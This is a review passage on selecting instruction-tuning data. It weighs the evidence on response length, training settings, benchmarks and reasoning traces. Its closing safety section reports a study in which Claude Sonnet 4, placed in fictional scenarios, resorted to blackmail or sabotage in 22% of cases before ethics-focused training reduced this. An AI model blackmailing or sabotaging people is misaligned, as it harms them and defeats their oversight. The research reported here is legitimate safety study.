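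These checks show that Shen and GPT-4 have similar tastes, and that the wording of the prompt matters little. But a judge that could not set aside its preference for length would also give nearly the same verdicts under both prompts. One of Shen's examples counts against the claim that more detail is more helpful. It asked which of several listed categories the magazine *Inc.* belonged to. One model answered "Business News". The other wrote a paragraph about the magazine's subjects and circulation without naming a category from the list. GPT-4 scored the label 7 and the paragraph 9, and Shen also preferred the paragraph, though someone sorting magazines would surely want the label.

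Shen's benchmark results give some support for selecting long examples that does not depend on a judge's preferences. Averaged over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on Alpaca's longest thousand examples scored 49.9, against 48.1 for quality selection, 47.9 for random selection and 46.2 for the full pool. The untuned base model scored 47.4. Training on the longest examples from Dolly also gave the highest score for that dataset (50.5), but with Evol-Instruct it gave 49.2, below random selection (49.3) and quality selection (50.2). Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so a helpful-sounding style alone does not readily explain the gains with Alpaca and Dolly.

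Another possible explanation is that a model trained on the longest responses does well because it has practised open-ended writing, which many of the test prompts require. Long answers to other kinds of question might not help as much. Shen's analysis found that 70% of the instructions in the longest thousand examples from Alpaca-52k have "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" as their main verb. Selecting by response length therefore keeps stories, essays and letters and drops most classification, arithmetic and short factual questions. The selection from Evol-Instruct is more mixed, with ten verbs, including "modify", "implement" and "solve", accounting for just over half of the instructions.

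Researchers could separate these explanations by selecting the longest responses within each kind of task, or by training on long and short answers to the same instructions. Neither Shen nor Zhao and colleagues did this. Zhao and colleagues' refined set comes closest, because it keeps the instructions and changes only the responses. Its large gain over the unrefined set suggests that how responses are written matters a good deal even when the tasks stay the same, though the rewriting may have improved content as well as style.

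### Changing the training settings

The comparison between LIMA and the longest-1,000 set also depends on the training settings. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) surveyed studies that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 general examples. The studies used 3 to 15 epochs, batch sizes from 8 to 128 and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, usually without explaining the choice.

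Moon and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA and on the longest-1,000 set under 16 combinations of settings, with two values each for learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs. GPT-4o compared the models' answers to prompts from Koala, MT-Bench and Self-Instruct. They list five combinations under which a researcher could report that the longest-1,000 set was better, and two under which a researcher could report that LIMA was better. They repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and again found that the conclusion varied with the settings.

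The 16 combinations don't all deserve equal weight, because a researcher would want to use the one that trains the best model. Moon and colleagues compared each combination with a common baseline on Koala's 180 prompts. Both combinations that favoured LIMA trained poor models from either dataset, and the longest-1,000 set fell further below its baseline. Under one of them, it lost to its baseline 145 to 30, while LIMA lost 109 to 61. But three of the five combinations that favoured the longest-1,000 set were also clearly worse than the baseline for both datasets.

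The best results on Llama-2-7B came from 15 epochs, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002, with either schedule. Moon and colleagues write that with these settings the longest-1,000 set "can arguably be considered superior" to LIMA, in line with the original result. "Arguably" seems right, because they list five combinations that favour the longest-1,000 set, and neither of these two is among them.

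The best settings also differ between base models. On Mistral-7B, the longest-1,000 set gained most from a different combination, which beat the baseline 129 to 45, while the same change helped LIMA only slightly (92 to 81). Using the same settings for both datasets is therefore not necessarily fair, even though only the data differs. Each dataset needs its own search for good settings, so Zhao and colleagues' 18-point lead over LIMA on Llama-2-7B looks less secure than a comparison on 1,030 prompts would suggest.

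Moon and colleagues also found that training for three epochs, the most common choice in their survey, produced much weaker models than training for 15. Shen trained for three epochs, so with longer training Shen's small sets might do better against the full pools, and their ranking against one another might change.

### Equal numbers of tokens

A thousand long responses contain much more text than a thousand random ones, so comparisons at an equal number of examples give the length rule more training data. Training on the long responses also takes more compute, because compute depends on the number of tokens. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) describes a method for choosing examples under a fixed token budget. It divides each example's estimated value by its length raised to a power, then takes the highest-ranked examples until the budget runs out. Powers between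 1.4 and 1.8 worked well across tasks. With the default of 1.6, an example twice as long needs about three times the estimated value to rank equally.

"Length" there means the length of the whole example, including the instruction, but studies of data selection do not always measure length the same way. In *MADS*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their selection method did better than a random set of matching length, but they matched the length of the instructions, so the comparison does not test a rule about response length.

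Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested several measures with the number of tokens held roughly equal. They sorted the examples in a dataset by one measure, cut the sorted list into three bins with about the same total number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. If a measure tracks usefulness, the model trained on the highest bin should do best. They tried four measures:

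- the length of the whole example;
- the response ratio, which is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens;
- the similarity in meaning between prompt and response;
- how rare the response's tokens are in the dataset.

The response ratio is the response's length divided by the request's, so a longer response can have a lower ratio. A 10-token request with a 50-token answer has a ratio of 5, while a 500-token article with a 100-token summary has a ratio of 0.2. Examples with high ratios can also be short overall. In FLAN, one of the two datasets in the study, 85.5% of the examples with the highest ratios fell into the bin with the shortest total length, and 4.5% fell into the bin with the longest.

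Across two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets, the response ratio was the most reliable guide. Models trained on its highest bin had the lowest perplexity, meaning they best predicted held-out reference answers. Necula and colleagues also checked whether the ratio was only a proxy for similarity in meaning. On FLAN, the middle similarity bin had performed best, and it contained about half of the high-ratio examples. When they removed those examples and sorted the rest again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the most similar examples barely changed the results for the response ratio.

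Necula and colleagues see this as support for the length rule under a fairer budget. It does suggest that the benefit doesn't come only from training on more total tokens. But the budget counted prompts as well as responses, so the high-ratio bins still contained more response text to imitate. In FLAN, the median high-ratio example had a 44-token prompt and an answer of about 25 tokens, while the median for the other bins was a 114-token prompt and a 3-token answer. This fits the idea that models gain simply from having more answer text to learn from. The extra answer text may also have helped on the perplexity test. If the test averages over tokens, as is usual, longer reference answers count for more, and the high-ratio models had trained on the material most similar to them.

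The answers in this study are also far shorter than those the length rule selects. In Natural Instructions, the other dataset, the median answer was 9 tokens in the highest bin and a single token in the others. The experiment mostly compares labels with phrases and sentences, so it is more relevant to the failure of the shortest examples than to the choice between moderately long and very long responses. Necula and colleagues ran each configuration with one random seed and trained on 10% subsets, which still came to about 275,000 examples each. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the models' answers, the scores for the different bins overlapped heavily, so only the perplexity result is clear.

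## Tests with checkable answers, and what they leave out

Multiple-choice questions have fixed right answers, so scoring them avoids the problem of judges who prefer long answers. Zhao and colleagues used tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% before fine-tuning. Training on all of Alpaca-52k barely changed that, while the longest-1,000 set and the small AlpaGasus set each added about a point. LIMA raised the average to 55.9%, and the refined set raised it to 56.4%, or 56.5% with NEFTune.

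LIMA beat the unrefined longest-1,000 set by nearly two points on the base model where judges most clearly preferred the longest-1,000 set. The refined set's half-point lead over LIMA could easily be due to chance. On Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, the longest-1,000 set and LIMA scored about the same.

### Where the gains came from

The leaderboard had six tests, and Zhao and colleagues left out two. One was HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Some of its passages come from wikiHow, one of LIMA's sources. They found several articles in both HellaSwag and LIMA, including one on teaching a child to use scissors, and the LIMA model's HellaSwag score was suspiciously high. The other was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which they dropped because every model failed it. The remaining four tests were all multiple-choice, so none required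 a model to write out an answer.

| Test, scores in % | Llama-2-7B, untuned | All of Alpaca-52k | Refined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 52.99 | 53.92 | 56.74 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.56 | 47.05 | 46.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.97 | 40.32 | 49.59 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.72 | 71.82 | 72.45 |

About four-fifths of the refined set's gain comes from TruthfulQA. The score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, hardly changed, and the Winogrande score fell slightly. The pattern is similar on Llama-2-13B, where the average rose by less than two points and TruthfulQA accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

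Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can improve factuality. They contrast this with earlier work in which judges rated models trained to imitate ChatGPT well, though the models did no better on benchmarks. But a model can score higher without learning new facts. TruthfulQA uses questions that people often answer with a popular myth. The web contains both the myths and their corrections, so a base model may repeat a myth, and training it to answer like a careful assistant would make the correction more likely. Zhao and colleagues assume that all their Llama-2-7B models have the same factual knowledge from pretraining, and suggest that fine-tuning affects how well a model uses it.

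The flat MMLU score supports this explanation, since a thousand responses can't contain many of the facts that MMLU tests. A more direct test would be to give the untuned model a prompt describing a careful assistant and check whether its TruthfulQA score rose by as much. If it did, the knowledge must already have been in the untuned model. Without that test, it remains possible that the tuned model learned a habit of correcting myths from the refined responses, which GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote.

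Zhao and colleagues also tested three summarisation tasks, scoring each summary by how many words and phrases it shared with a reference. Models trained on the longest-1,000 set and on AlpaGasus scored within half a point of each other on all three. Training on long responses did not noticeably harm summarisation, but it gave no clear advantage over selecting data by quality score.

### Following explicit constraints

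Users also want a model to do exactly what they ask. IFEval tests this with instructions that a program can verify, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. Yang and colleagues used it to compare ways of selecting fine-tuning examples. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model, trained on examples from Alpaca-52k, met every constraint under strict scoring.

| Selection method | Llama-2-13B, 1,000 examples | Llama-2-13B, 5,000 | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | Llama-2-7B, 5,000 |
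|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest responses | 19.41 | 21.99 | 20.33 | 21.63 |
| Longest instructions | 18.30 | 27.36 | 19.78 | 22.92 |
| Feature diversity | 26.80 | 26.99 | 18.85 | 25.51 |

Training Llama-2-13B on the full pool gave 36.23%, nearly twice the score from training on the 1,000 longest responses. Zhao and colleagues' AlpacaEval results for the same base model showed the reverse, with the longest-1,000 set beating the full pool. The longest-1,000 set favours open-ended writing, so it probably gives a model little practice in obeying exact constraints. The full pool may have helped simply by containing many more kinds of request.

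Using five times as many long responses added less than three points on Llama-2-13B, while five times as many long instructions added nine. Long instructions probably contain more requirements, which the length rule doesn't measure.

The "feature diversity" method selects examples using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a language model's internal activity at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features often correspond to recognisable topics or patterns. Yang and colleagues' autoencoder had 131,072 features and allowed 128 to be active at a time. The method goes through the examples, starting with the longest instructions, and keeps an example if it activates a feature that none of the kept examples activate.

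On Llama-2-13B, this method beat the longest 1,000 responses by 7.4 points. But elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues report a score of 24.21% for what appears to be the same method, pool and number of examples, which would cut the lead to 4.8 points. On Llama-2-7B, the three methods were within 1.5 points of one another at 1,000 examples, with the longest responses slightly ahead. The advantage of feature diversity appeared only with larger selections, although Yang and colleagues write that their methods consistently outperformed the others on this model.

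They also offer an explanation for the length rule's success. Across Alpaca, the length of a text had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of features it activated, which they take as evidence that longer responses contain more learnable information. But longer text would activate more features whatever its quality. Suppose that feature *j* has a probability *p*ⱼ of being active at any given token, independently of the others. The expected number of different features active somewhere in a text of *L* tokens is then

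Σⱼ [1 − (1 − *p*ⱼ)ᴸ]

This sum grows with *L* even if the tokens are random. The correlation would be more informative if Yang and colleagues had compared texts of equal length and shown that those with more features trained better models.

### Larger pools and newer models

Alpaca-52k is small and comes from a single source, so results on it may not carry over to the pools developers use. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tested selection methods on the million-example OpenHermes-2.5 and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Each method chose 10,000 examples. The researchers also made five random selections, which show how much scores vary by chance. The table gives averages over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and constraint-following.

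| Base model and pool | Five random draws | Best of six selection methods | Selection by length | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.64 to 54.01 | 53.45 | 56.23 | 57.17 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 52.79 to 54.35 | 54.59 | 55.51 | 54.58 |
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.04 to 59.26 | 59.58 | 58.20 | 59.73 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.52 to 59.55 | 60.50 | 58.58 | 61.65 |

None of the six methods ever beat the best-scoring random draw by a full point. Selecting by length clearly helped Llama-3-8B on both pools, and on WildChat it beat training on the whole pool. It did not help Qwen2-7B, where its scores fell within the range of the random draws. Two models are not much evidence for the researchers' view that weaker base models gain most from long texts.

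They also grouped similar examples into clusters, then selected by length within each cluster, in proportion to its size. This keeps the subjects varied, much as preserving OpenHermes's mix of sources did for Zhao and colleagues. It may also explain why long examples did well here on IFEval, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of Llama-3-8B's gain over the average random draw from OpenHermes. IFEval counts twice in the average because both its strict and loose scores are included.

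*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) tested the length rule on two newer base models. The pool was the Alpaca instructions with answers by GPT-4, and each method selected 5% of it, about 2,600 examples. The table shows GSM8K separately from the average of five other tests: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The T-SHIRT figures are for the version that did best on Llama-3.1-8B.

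| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, five tests | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, five tests | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 58.2 | 32.8 | 64.5 | 77.1 |
| Random 5% | 59.9 | 30.7 | 66.7 | 33.1 |
| Longest 5% | 60.9 | 51.3 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
| T-SHIRT 5% | 62.3 | 53.8 | 67.5 | 87.2 |

The longest responses beat a random selection by a point or less on the five tests, but by 21 and 51 points on GSM8K. The difference on Qwen-2.5-7B is far too large to reflect a change in the model's arithmetic ability. Every selection method except random choice brought it above 82%, so evidently it could already solve most of the problems. The randomly chosen examples may have trained it to answer without showing its working, or in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. Either way, the choice of examples mainly affected whether the model used an ability it already had. Zhao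 and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because their weaker models failed GSM8K whatever data they were trained on.

T-SHIRT, Fu and colleagues' own method, beat the longest responses by 1.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and half a point on Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over all six tests. It builds on instruction-following difficulty, a score that measures how little an instruction helps a small model predict the response. Selecting by that score also did slightly better than selecting by length in this experiment. On OpenHermes, however, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* found that it did worse than all five random draws with both base models, partly because it favoured very short instructions. The length rule never did that badly in either study. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, it had the highest length-controlled AlpacaEval score of any method on both base models, and they list its running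 time as zero hours.

### Reasoning traces

Developers now also fine-tune models on reasoning traces, in which a stronger model works through a problem before answering. A long trace may mean the problem is hard. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini and reduced them to a set of 1,000, called s1K. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They then repeatedly picked a subject area at random and drew a question from it, favoring questions with longer traces. To test this procedure, they also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets chosen in other ways, including one made up of the 1,000 longest traces.

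| Training examples | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH500 (mixed maths problems) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 longest | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the longest traces gave no better results in mathematics than training on random ones, but it produced about 15 more correct answers on the 198 science questions. Its AIME score was well below s1K's, but the gap is only five of the test's 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.7 points worse to no difference. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reprints the comparison and still concludes that selection should combine quality, difficulty and diversity. Since s1K itself favours longer traces, the results are stronger evidence against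 selecting by length alone than against using length at all.

A trace can be long because the problem is hard or because the model went wrong. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers from their finished model, allowing longer attempts lowered its accuracy. They suggest that the model was more often on the right track from the start in short attempts and had to backtrack in long ones. Mistakes in the training traces don't seem to matter much. An automated grader marked only 53.6% of the s1K answers correct, but training on them still produced a strong model. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples "activate" this ability. They compare this idea to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis.

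Training on longer traces also changes how much computation a model uses when it answers. *Z1* (2025), which trained models on reasoning about code, compared training examples averaging 2,216 tokens with examples averaging 807. The model trained on the longer examples spent more tokens reasoning before it answered. If such a model does better, the extra reasoning on each question may be part of the reason.

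A preference for length can also enter a selection method unnoticed. Some methods keep the reasoning traces whose tokens have the highest average log probability under a model. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that these methods favour traces with long individual steps. The first token of a step is usually hard to predict, because the reasoning could go in many directions. If it has log probability *a* and the other tokens average *b*, a step of *n* tokens averages *b* + (*a* − *b*)/*n*. Since *a* is lower than *b*, the average rises as the step gets longer, even if the reasoning is no better. Two corrections for this bias improved average accuracy by 6.28% and 9.08% over the leading method of this kind. The bias depended much less on the length of the whole response, so the result doesn't directly contradict the length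 rule, but it does show that removing a preference for length can improve a selection.

### Safety and conduct

All of these tests measure knowledge, reasoning or instruction following. An assistant also has to decide when to refuse, and Zhao and colleagues say they did not explore safety. If the pool's refusals are brief, the length rule would discard them along with the other short responses, which may make the model less safe. Nobody has reported how many refusals are in the longest-1,000 set.

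Zhou and colleagues included 13 malicious or toxic prompts in LIMA's training data and wrote responses that refused all or part of the request and explained why. They then tested the finished model on 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them. It responded safely to only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, which implies 18 of the other 20. It sometimes refused outright, for instance when asked for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe response when the bad intent was implicit. They did not train a version without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much of the safe behaviour came from those examples. A 40% failure rate on malicious requests is poor for an assistant, though ten prompts give only a rough estimate.

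More recent work suggests that the content of such examples can matter a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmail or sabotage, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaved well reduced this only to 15%, but responses that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour to around 1%, although it contained no situations like those in the test. Training on this set also produced better results on a separate, broader assessment than training on near-copies of the test. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its conduct.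 Without that step, the rate was 19%. Zhao and colleagues' refinement step was similar, but it aimed to improve structure and detail rather than values. The advice set contained 3 million tokens, about four times as many as LIMA, and Claude Sonnet 4 had already been trained extensively, so the result does not show that a thousand examples could do the same for a base model.
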